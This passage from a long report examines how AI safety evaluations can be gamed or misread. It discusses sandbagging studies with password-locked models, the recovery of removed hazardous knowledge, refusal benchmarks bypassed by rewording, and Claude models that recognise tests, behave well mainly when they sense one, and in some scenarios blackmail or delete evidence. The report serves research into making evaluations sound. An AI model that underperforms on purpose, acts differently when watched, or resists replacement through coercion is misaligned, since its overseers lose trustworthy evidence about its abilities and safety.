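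To prevent this, METR suggested using its public tasks as a development suite and its non-public tasks as a test suite. The tester first uses the development tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training, and only then runs the test tasks. If there are several versions of the model or its tools, the tester should use the strongest. Work on the development tasks can stop once the tester has fixed the trivial failures and dealt with every major kind of failure that remains. If new kinds keep appearing, the tester need only deal with the five most important.

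The guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it even during the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
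| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of budget | Either fixes it during the final test, or works on it beforehand and lets the remaining failures stand |

A spurious failure is weak evidence about a model's ability, and one small fix works for nearly every task. METR suggested that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct such a failure. A failure caused by a tradeoff is harder to fix because the change may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, telling the model to check its work less would save budget on one task but cause mistakes on another.

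METR's guidelines call for more scrutiny of decisions that lower the score than of decisions that raise it. If the score is significantly lower after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR counts that as evidence of gaming. Testers can drop a task on which the model did surprisingly well only if they have specific evidence that the model memorised the solution, such as long verbatim quotation. If they suspect a success for some other reason, they should alter and repeat the task only if they find a clear bug or if the task has also become much easier for people.

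The pattern of results can also indicate a problem with the testing. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers' improvements help only on the tasks they worked on. Testers must explain each failed run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it.

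METR offered less guidance on what to do after a model crosses a threshold. Its first tests were rough and deliberately cautious, so it expected that the right response would often be to pause and build better ones. It warned that developers would then have strong pressure and ample opportunity to design new tests that gave the result they wanted, or to game the tests. It called for independent experts, and where possible the public, to scrutinise the new tests, but had not worked out a procedure for this.

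METR also did not consider it a high priority to keep test tasks secret. In 2024, developers mostly trained models as chat assistants, which did badly at long independent tasks unless somebody worked to improve them. A developer could therefore get a low score without knowing the tasks. The main exception METR named was a model that is naturally good at such tasks but has been trained by its developer to fail the ones in the test. Elicitation on other tasks wouldn't undo that training. This exception matters more today because developers now train models to work as agents and can no longer count on a low score by default.

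### What evaluators do now

METR has since added checks that depend on information from developers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. It also revealed many cases of cheating.

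For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own coding tools. This access directly addresses the problems of weak checkpoints, refusals and poor tools. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, also with raw reasoning. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

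These arrangements still depend on the developer's honesty and permission. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers can also do thorough elicitation themselves. For gpt-oss, OpenAI imitated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In the cyber tests, it trained the model on high-school and college hacking challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. This split is much like METR's. The strengthened model fell short of OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level for biology and cybersecurity, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This kind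 of testing matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't add controls after release.

### Models trained to fail a test

A developer could also train or instruct a model to do badly on particular tasks. The evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers built such models themselves.

Van der Weij and colleagues brought the idea of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, into AI evaluation in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a sandbagging experiment in which researchers used the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. The result is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted, because the researchers had told it to underperform. It is more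 troubling for an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer, because the developer could lower a model's score by adding only a sentence or two to the system prompt.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and multiple-choice questions, and then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often recovered hidden ability in others, even when those subjects had different passwords.

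Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, was less reliable. It worked on coding, but in mathematics the locked models got so few answers right that there was little to reward. In a small test with simple functions, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that acquired it later. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to simulate a developer determined to deceive auditors, who might use methods that make a model resist further training.

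Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *Exploration Hacking*, they trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of test cases normally and 20% when it saw the sign. In the most thoroughly trained version, reinforcement learning left the low score almost unchanged, but about 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model restored normal performance. On a biology test, a similar model's score rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps.

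Training on good demonstrations may therefore recover an ability that training on rewards can't. Producing those demonstrations was easy for these tasks, but it could be much harder when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of human experts.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without retraining. They compared a model's internal activity when it performed honestly and when it underperformed, and found a direction, v, that separated the two. They then set the activity's value along v to its honest value, t, by replacing the activity h with h − (h·v)v + tv. In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it performed honestly. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached about +31 and then jumped, so setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the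 lost performance.

Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. It recovered only 44% on one model from an earlier study, and it failed against circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity again each time the model runs. It also needs a few examples of the model performing at full ability, which the researchers could get by using the password. An evaluator who doesn't know the password would have to find them some other way.

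In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether evaluators could tell which models were underperforming. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests. It gave some of the harmless ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

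Detectors that read a model's internal activity gave the best evidence before training was allowed, but the double negatives also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such detectors vary between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had proposed adding random noise to a model's weights as a check, but this was also unreliable. On average, the best noisy score was 9% above the original on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4% above it on other tasks.

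Oak, one of the underperforming models, was much like the exception METR had described. It did badly only on a set of hacking challenges. The blue team had no time to train Oak on those, so they trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges and declared it harmless. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single solved hacking challenge, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

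An evaluator who works only on development tasks can miss a weakness that appears only on the test. Training on the test tasks removes the weakness, but can also teach the model something new. Training raised Oak's score by far more than the password did, which added only 13 points. It also raised one harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points. At tic-tac-toe, a single demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

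Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible underperformance, but warn that a higher score doesn't prove the model was hiding anything. For a release decision, removing underperformance matters more than proving it was there, because a score that stays too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while one that is too high may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

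## Safeguards fitted to the benchmarks that measure them

Good sets of harmful requests are expensive because experts have to write them and other experts have to check that the requests don't reveal anything dangerous. Researchers therefore reuse a few public sets. A developer can turn the requests in one of these sets into training examples for a safeguard, compare several versions of the safeguard by their scores on the same set, and then publish the best version's score as a measure of safety.

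Each use fits the safeguard more closely to the set, so the published score says less about requests outside it.

The safeguard may also fit something that all the benchmark's items share, such as a style of wording, an answer format or an automated grader. Testing on new items of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because they would share that feature too.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Knowledge removal, also called unlearning, is further training meant to erase that knowledge. Researchers usually measure unlearning with the test published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The test, whose full name is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its questions cover knowledge close to what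 a weapon-maker would need, because publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would itself help attackers.

Li and colleagues intended WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to guide its removal. They also suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger more thorough testing, such as red teaming by biosecurity experts. If WMDP were used this way, a developer could avoid the extra testing by removing knowledge until the score fell below the threshold.

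They reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous. As with any proxy, though, a low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge once a developer has worked to lower the score.

For their removal method, CUT, they recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt told it that it was a novice at a subject, such as penetration testing, and again when a prompt told it that it was an expert. The difference between the two gave a direction that represented not knowing the subject. They then trained the model on hazardous texts, the removal corpus, so that its activity moved in that direction, and penalised any change in its activity on Wikipedia text. They minimised L = L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets how much preserving other knowledge counts. They did not train on the WMDP questions.

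The table gives accuracy before and after removal for two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2% → 40.5% | 54.4% → 50.2% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
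| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| All general-knowledge subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The last four rows come from MMLU, a separate exam covering many subjects. The models lost most of their virology knowledge and some of their computer security knowledge, which makes them less useful to students and defenders. But the loss is also evidence against narrow overfitting, since a model that had only learned to fail WMDP questions would have kept its virology score on MMLU.

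Li and colleagues also ran a more direct check with 122 biology questions that they had set aside as too sensitive to publish while writing the test. Both models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after CUT was applied. If CUT had fitted the individual public questions, accuracy on the private ones should have been higher afterward.

With 122 questions, the margin of error on a score near 30% is about eight percentage points either way, so the check would detect a large gap but could miss a small one. The check covered only biology. The private questions were written through the same process and in the same format as the public ones. The biology part of the removal corpus included papers that the experts had used to write the public questions, and the private questions may well draw on the same literature. The check therefore makes it unlikely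 that CUT fitted particular questions, but it can't show whether the knowledge would stay hidden if someone asked for it in another way.

### Knowledge that survives a low score

Later work found that the hidden knowledge can often be recovered. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied RMU, a removal method from the team behind WMDP. RMU had lowered a model's biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, but they were able to bring it back to about its original level, which showed that RMU had left most of the knowledge in place.

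They also trained a copy of the same model to refuse questions on these subjects, without trying to remove any knowledge, and it scored 27.9%, slightly lower than the RMU version. The scoring method was meant to work despite refusals, because it takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not the model would answer in words. Even so, the scores didn't distinguish a model trained to refuse from one whose knowledge had supposedly been removed.

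In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether unlearned knowledge stays removed over a multi-turn conversation. They compared RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the text to be forgotten, with two families of methods that work on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign that text a lower probability, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer. They asked the model each WMDP biology question, then asked it to reconsider without saying whether its first answer was right.

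| Removal method | Llama 3 8B: first answer → reconsidered | Zephyr-7B: first answer → reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% → 66% | 63% → 55% |
| Gradient ascent, three versions | 25–26% → 41–48% | 25% → 29–33% |
| NPO, three versions | 25% → 48–53% | 25–26% → 25–37% |
| RMU | 27% → 27% | 32% → 29% |

On Llama, simply asking again recovered more than a third of the lost accuracy, and at most about two-thirds, under every version of the first two methods. The gains on Zephyr were smaller, and accuracy didn't improve noticeably under one version.

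In another test, Pan and Wang took the questions that a model had got wrong and barred it from repeating its first choice. A model with no relevant knowledge would pick the right answer from the remaining three options a third of the time. The Llama models treated with gradient ascent or NPO did so 60% to 68% of the time. These models may have learned to give mostly the same letter regardless of the question, which would produce a score close to 25% and leave the knowledge available once that letter was ruled out. Several of the treated models had almost identical first scores, of 24.90% or 24.98%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

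RMU did much better in these conversations, but part of its stability may come from a failure to react to correction. When told that its answer was wrong, the original Llama model almost always chose a different one, while the RMU version did so only 18% of the time. Pan and Wang think the model may have become rigid on the subject without losing the knowledge more deeply. Łucki and colleagues' recovery of that kind of knowledge supports this view, since a model that sticks to its wrong answers can still contain the right ones.

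These results also show that choosing a model by its benchmark score can favor the less safe one if users ask it to reconsider. A developer who wanted the Llama model with the lowest WMDP score would choose the basic NPO version, at 24.9%, over the RMU version, at 26.9%. After a request to reconsider, however, the NPO version scores 48%, while the RMU version still scores 27%.

Even an unrelated conversation could weaken the removal of hazardous knowledge. Pan and Wang had models answer other questions, including some on sociology, before one WMDP question. The treated Llama models became more accurate whatever the earlier conversation was about, although the experiment involved no attack. A test that asks each question once, in a fresh conversation, would miss this effect.

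### A loose match between the corpus and the questions

A removal method can only erase facts that the removal corpus helps it find. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how well the WMDP corpus covers the WMDP questions by searching the corpus for the longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cyber questions.

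A question can share a word with the corpus even when the corpus doesn't help answer it. Hu and colleagues examined five of the cyber matches and judged only one to be genuine. Another was for a question about how Windows stores passwords, where the matching word "special" appeared in the corpus only as part of "specially", in a document about memory on Android phones. A third was for a question about the output of a short program, which a model has to work out and can't recall from any document. From this they estimated that the corpus covers roughly 10–15% of the cyber questions.

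That estimate is rough. Applying one genuine match in five to 46.1% gives about 9%, but a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 70%. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for a mismatch, because their own removal method lowered the cyber score by only three to five points.

Even so, a low figure would change how to read the earlier results. If the corpus covered 15% of the cyber questions and the model originally knew all of those answers, erasing them and leaving the model to guess would lower its overall score by about 11 points. CUT lowered Zephyr's cyber score by 18 points, so in that case some of the fall must have come from disrupting the model's ability to handle the subject more broadly. Hu and colleagues make this argument about RMU too. A very low score can mean that a method removed a lot of knowledge, or that it made the model worse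 at anything resembling cybersecurity.

Wide disruption undermines the claim that specific knowledge has gone, although it isn't overfitting to individual questions and may even be useful to a developer who wants a model that is bad at hacking. The biology figures raise the opposite concern. The match there is close partly because the corpus contains source papers for the questions, so the benchmark may overstate how well a developer could remove knowledge of dangerous biology that nobody had collected into a corpus.

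Hu and colleagues still consider WMDP useful for measuring whether a model has hazardous abilities in these fields. Li and colleagues had themselves warned that relying on it alone after removing hazardous knowledge could give a false sense of safety. Before using a low WMDP score after removal to support a release decision, developers also need to question the model in other ways and seriously try to recover the removed knowledge.

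### Refusal benchmarks and alarming words

Most safeguards against misuse rely on training models to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined two of the most widely used public sets for measuring refusals, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench. Many of the requests contain wording that makes their harmful intent obvious, which a real attacker would have little reason to include. Removing this wording raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%.

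Under a rule that allowed 5% of attacks to succeed, the average model would pass easily with the original requests and fail badly with the reworded ones. The models evidently relied much more on how a request sounded than on what the person was asking for.

Models could have learned to refuse these requests from a developer's private data, since any large collection of harmful requests is likely to contain plenty of alarming words, so the result doesn't show that developers trained their models on AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found a similar pattern on other public sets, which suggests that the models learned a general response to such words more than they memorized particular items. Rewording can also make a request less clearly harmful, so some of the extra answers may have been reasonable, although the researchers tried to preserve the intent and used an AI judge to check whether answers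 were unsafe and practical. They work for Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the free sets are poor.

To show that a developer had fitted its model to AdvBench itself, an investigator would have to compare the model's refusal rate on AdvBench with its refusal rate on new requests that were equally blunt and harmful. Equal rates would point to a weakness in this style of test, and the developer might have done nothing improper.

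AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity between its requests on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-copy elsewhere in the set, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% in the mathematics sample used as its comparison.

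Repetition makes a test less informative than its size suggests. If a model refuses all of 520 unrelated requests, a tester can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 0.6% of such requests. If the 520 are variations on 100 ideas, and the model treats all variations of an idea alike, the limit rises to about 3%, though a developer could still report the smaller figure in good faith.

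Repetition also defeats the usual precaution of training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other. If a developer splits AdvBench at random, many requests in the test half will have near-copies in the training half, which is contamination by the definition used here. Testing on a different benchmark may not solve the problem, because several later ones, including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, draw partly on AdvBench or HarmBench. A developer that trains on one benchmark and tests on another needs to check how much they overlap.

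### Keeping training and final tests apart

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, show how to avoid most of this. They wanted models that refuse a plainly worded harmful request to also refuse it when it is disguised. Starting from HarmBench, they kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The more effective of their two methods trained the model to respond to the disguised request as it had to the plain one.

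They used four other datasets for the final results.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training | HarmBench | None |
| Choosing between versions | HarmBench | OR-Bench |
| Final test | ClearHarm, WildguardTest | XSTest, WildJailbreak |

On ClearHarm, the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The experiment didn't use ClearHarm to train the model or to select a version of it, so the improvement can't come from memorising HarmBench requests or from picking a version that scored well on the test by chance. This makes it much stronger evidence than an equally large fall on HarmBench would have been.

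The separation isn't complete. HarmBench served for both training and selection, so the scores used to choose a version of the safeguard probably overstated its performance, although this doesn't affect the final tests directly. The final tests also mixed kinds of disguise used in training with kinds that weren't. Some of the fall to 2.9% may reflect familiar disguises applied to new requests, but the single figure doesn't show how much. To measure how the safeguard would handle a new kind of attack, a developer would have to report results for the unfamiliar disguises separately.

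The grader also links the stages. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge both harmful and harmless answers. If training produces a style of answer that this grader wrongly counts as a refusal, testing on new requests won't expose the mistake, because the same grader will repeat it. Having people or an unrelated model grade a sample would be a useful check, especially when a release depends on a small difference in scores.

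The tests include harmless requests because a model can get an attack success rate of 0% by refusing everything. Irpan and colleagues chose between versions using the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, 2sh/(s + h), where s is the share of harmful requests refused and h is the share of harmless ones answered. A version that refused everything would score zero. Averaged over the final tests, Gemini had an attack success rate of 5.7% and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests after the more effective method, compared with 38.1% and 88.3% after the gentler one. By the same formula, these results score about 0.84 and 0.73, so the safer version ranks higher even though it refuses more harmless requests.

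The helpfulness figures come from only 191 harmless requests, all of which resemble harmful ones, so they overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. A release rule based only on attack success would ignore refusals of harmless requests and give developers a reason to train their models to refuse anything that resembled the test.

These four datasets are public, so later developers can train on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, addresses this problem in its AILuminate safety benchmark by publishing practice prompts and keeping the official test prompts hidden. A developer can still improve its model on the practice set, but improvements that depend on the exact practice prompts shouldn't carry over to the official grade. If the hidden prompts share the practice set's style and grader, a model fitted to that style and grader would still score better on the official test.

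### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model a dangerous ability, rather than removing the ability later or training the model to refuse. It can filter dangerous texts out of the training data, or leave out exercises in which the model practises a dangerous skill. Neither method requires test questions, so the developer has less opportunity to fit the safeguard to them. Overfitting can still occur if the developer decides what to leave out by looking at which tests the model is about to fail.

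Anthropic used the second approach for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks. The model's training data may still have included material about hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the data filtering only in general terms and attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvement.

Even so, Opus 5 was much better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It came close to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger cyber model, at finding software vulnerabilities, but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. This gap mattered for users because Anthropic gave Opus 5 less restrictive cyber filters than it gave Claude Fable 5, another of its models, and expected them to intervene about 85% less often.

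The evidence that the gap is real is fairly good. Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations, some public and some its own, and later found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations it reported for the newer model, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. A model fitted to a single benchmark wouldn't normally fall behind on all of these.

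In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours. This is also reassuring, because if Opus 5 had the full ability and it was merely suppressed on familiar tasks, extra time might have helped it catch up. Instead, the extra time helped Mythos 5 more, so the gap looks more like a real weakness in long, multi-step attacks.

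In outside tests, AISI judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they had access. Avoiding cyber training may have made Opus 5 worse at difficult exploits but not much worse at attacking easy targets, and many real victims are easy targets.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the training choice. Mowshowitz suspects that size matters too, because larger models seem to gain most on the hardest and most dangerous tasks. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would train two models of the same size on the same data, except that only one would get cyber tasks, and test both on a wide range of attacks that neither the training team nor the people choosing the data had seen.

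A broad effect should appear across different kinds of attack and persist when testers give the model better tools, more time and modest further training. The further training would distinguish an ability the model never learned from one it has but doesn't show. If a little training on unrelated material restored the skill, as it did for some models that had supposedly lost their knowledge of biology, the low score would be a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

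## Training that targets known tests of model behaviour

Safeguards against misuse mostly deal with harmful requests from users. Developers also test what a model does on its own initiative, and may train it on situations similar to those in the tests. Suppose a model in a simulated office reads in the company's email that managers plan to replace it, and blackmails an executive to stop them. The developer writes several hundred similar scenarios, rewards the model for behaving well in them and repeats the test, and the model no longer resorts to blackmail. The training may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned something narrower that produces the same score.

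Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations somebody built. *GPT 6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the GPT 6 Astra system card, asks developers who mean "better on the evals" to say so.

### What the model may have learned

The training may have taught the model the value the developer intended, for example that it shouldn't use private information to coerce anyone. It may instead have taught a narrow habit, such as refusing to act whenever a batch of company emails contains both a threat to the model and an employee's secret. Or the model may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only in them.

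All of these produce the same score on the test the developer trained for, but should give different results elsewhere, as this simplified table shows.

| Where the model is tested | Intended value | Narrow habit | Recognition of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known test | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| New scenarios that are obviously tests | Behaves well | Lapses | Behaves well |
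| New scenarios that look like real use | Behaves well | Lapses | Lapses |
| The known test, with the model's awareness of it suppressed | Behaves well | Behaves well | Lapses |

New scenarios expose a model that has learned to behave well only in situations like those in its training. If the model instead behaves well only when it recognises a test, the new scenarios must look like real use to expose it. Keeping a behaviour test secret is therefore not enough, because such a model will still pass if the test's scenarios are as contrived as those in training.

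Researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested much as Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities. They find directions in the model's internal activity that represent being in a test, and push the model away from them while it works. In practice a model probably learns a mixture, so researchers see rates of misbehaviour rise or fall a little instead of the clean pass or failure shown in the table. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* adds that researchers can't always tell whether a model is aware of a test, because methods for measuring awareness are imperfect.

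### Claude Sonnet 4.5

One test suite in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) contained 100 "synthetic honeypots", scenarios in which the model works as an agent and gets a chance to do something seriously wrong for its own ends. Anthropic disclosed that these scenarios came from a distribution "very similar" to ones it had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5's output also stated more than 80% of the time that the scenario seemed to be a test.

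The researchers then identified 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent tests, fiction or fakery, and suppressed them one at a time. They did the same on two other suites.

| Suite | Said it was in a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 scenarios) | Over 80% | 0% | Between 0% and 9%, depending on the direction |
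| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. Awareness of being tested may account for much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 there, since suppressing the direction with the largest effect, out of 14, brought back 8 or 9 of the 11 percentage points. Picking the most extreme result exaggerates the effect, though, and most directions brought back five points or fewer. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so the few points that returned are a small part of the improvement. Awareness could have a larger influence than these figures show, because the researchers may not have suppressed all of it.

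A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one honeypot test, company emails show that the model has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal direction that separated "undergoing testing" from "having a conversation", the model deleted the files. Recognising the test may have contributed to the original refusal, but Anthropic also considered that the intervention might have made the model reason less well.

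The financial-crimes result is the most reassuring, because the model rarely mentioned a test and suppression did not change its behaviour. The result is consistent with the model holding the intended value, but also with a habit learned from similar scenarios. Anthropic later indicated that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts resembling honeypots of this general type, so none of the suites is a clean held-out test.

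Anthropic also repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot from the same training run. The snapshot mentioned tests less and misbehaved slightly more often. When Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, it misbehaved considerably more than the final model did, and on the honeypots sometimes more than Sonnet 4. The later training therefore made the model more likely to treat a scenario as a test, but it also improved the model's behaviour in some way that persisted under suppression.

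In AISI's scenarios, a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the others when AISI asked the models directly to tell evaluations from real use. Anthropic concluded that the ability to tell them apart had probably been there since early in this stage of training, and that further training had made the idea of a test come up more readily in the model's reasoning. Anthropic didn't know exactly why, but suspected its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests.

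### The results Anthropic withheld for Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic declined to publish full results from one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three scenarios, Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested. Because the variants were so alike, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them as tests when it didn't write this, and so didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

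The company did disclose that the model had behaved almost perfectly, with a handful of edge cases that may have been misunderstandings. It considered this weak evidence of safety but said that a poor result would still have been concerning. These judgments are consistent. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a pass after tuning was little evidence of safety, but 20% of the dangerous models still failed, compared with 5% of the safe ones, so a failure quadrupled the odds that a model was dangerous.

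Withholding the score stopped readers from taking it at face value but also made the model harder to compare with others. Anthropic could have published the score next to the rate of awareness and let readers discount the score themselves.

The problem also affected Anthropic's main evidence, 830 conversations in which another AI model probed Haiku 4.5 for bad behaviour. Even after Anthropic filtered out some implausible scenarios, Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of knowing it was being tested in 9% of the conversations. That was more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1, down from more than seven times before the filtering. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that this awareness was hiding urgent problems. It based that view partly on an examination of the internals of Sonnet 4.5, a similar model, but did not examine Haiku 4.5 in the same way.

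### Taking the honeypots out of training

Anthropic tried to avoid making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, so it never trained the model on prompts resembling honeypots. Instead, it used conversations in which a user faces a problem that unethical behaviour would conveniently solve, and taught the model to reason about such situations. It also removed other kinds of training data that it suspected of increasing this awareness, but added none to discourage the model from mentioning tests.

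At first this seemed to work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release snapshot as a research assistant with opportunities to sabotage AI safety work. Without written reasoning, the snapshot raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. The study found no sabotage by either model, although both often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate.

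But awareness rose again as training continued, and Anthropic reported that the final model mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. The company suspected that the increase came from another part of the training, which taught the model to think about the motives behind a user's prompt. A model that does this will also consider that the user may be testing it. Removing scenarios that resemble the test is therefore not enough to prevent recognition, because more general training can also produce it.

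The removal may still have made the model's behaviour depend less on awareness. When Anthropic suppressed awareness in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose only slightly and in only a few settings. Blackmail became a little more common, but the results for research sabotage and for framing someone for crimes didn't change. In the broader automated audits, suppressing random directions had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the increase came from disturbing the model. Anthropic judged that awareness mattered less than it had for Sonnet 4.5, although it used somewhat different tests and directions for the two models. It also stopped using the blackmail suite and related tests as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

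A year later, the size of the effect was still in dispute. The LessWrong author cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look for substantive choices shaped by awareness of a test, and found them in 43% of audit conversations, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

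### Recognition that nobody trained for

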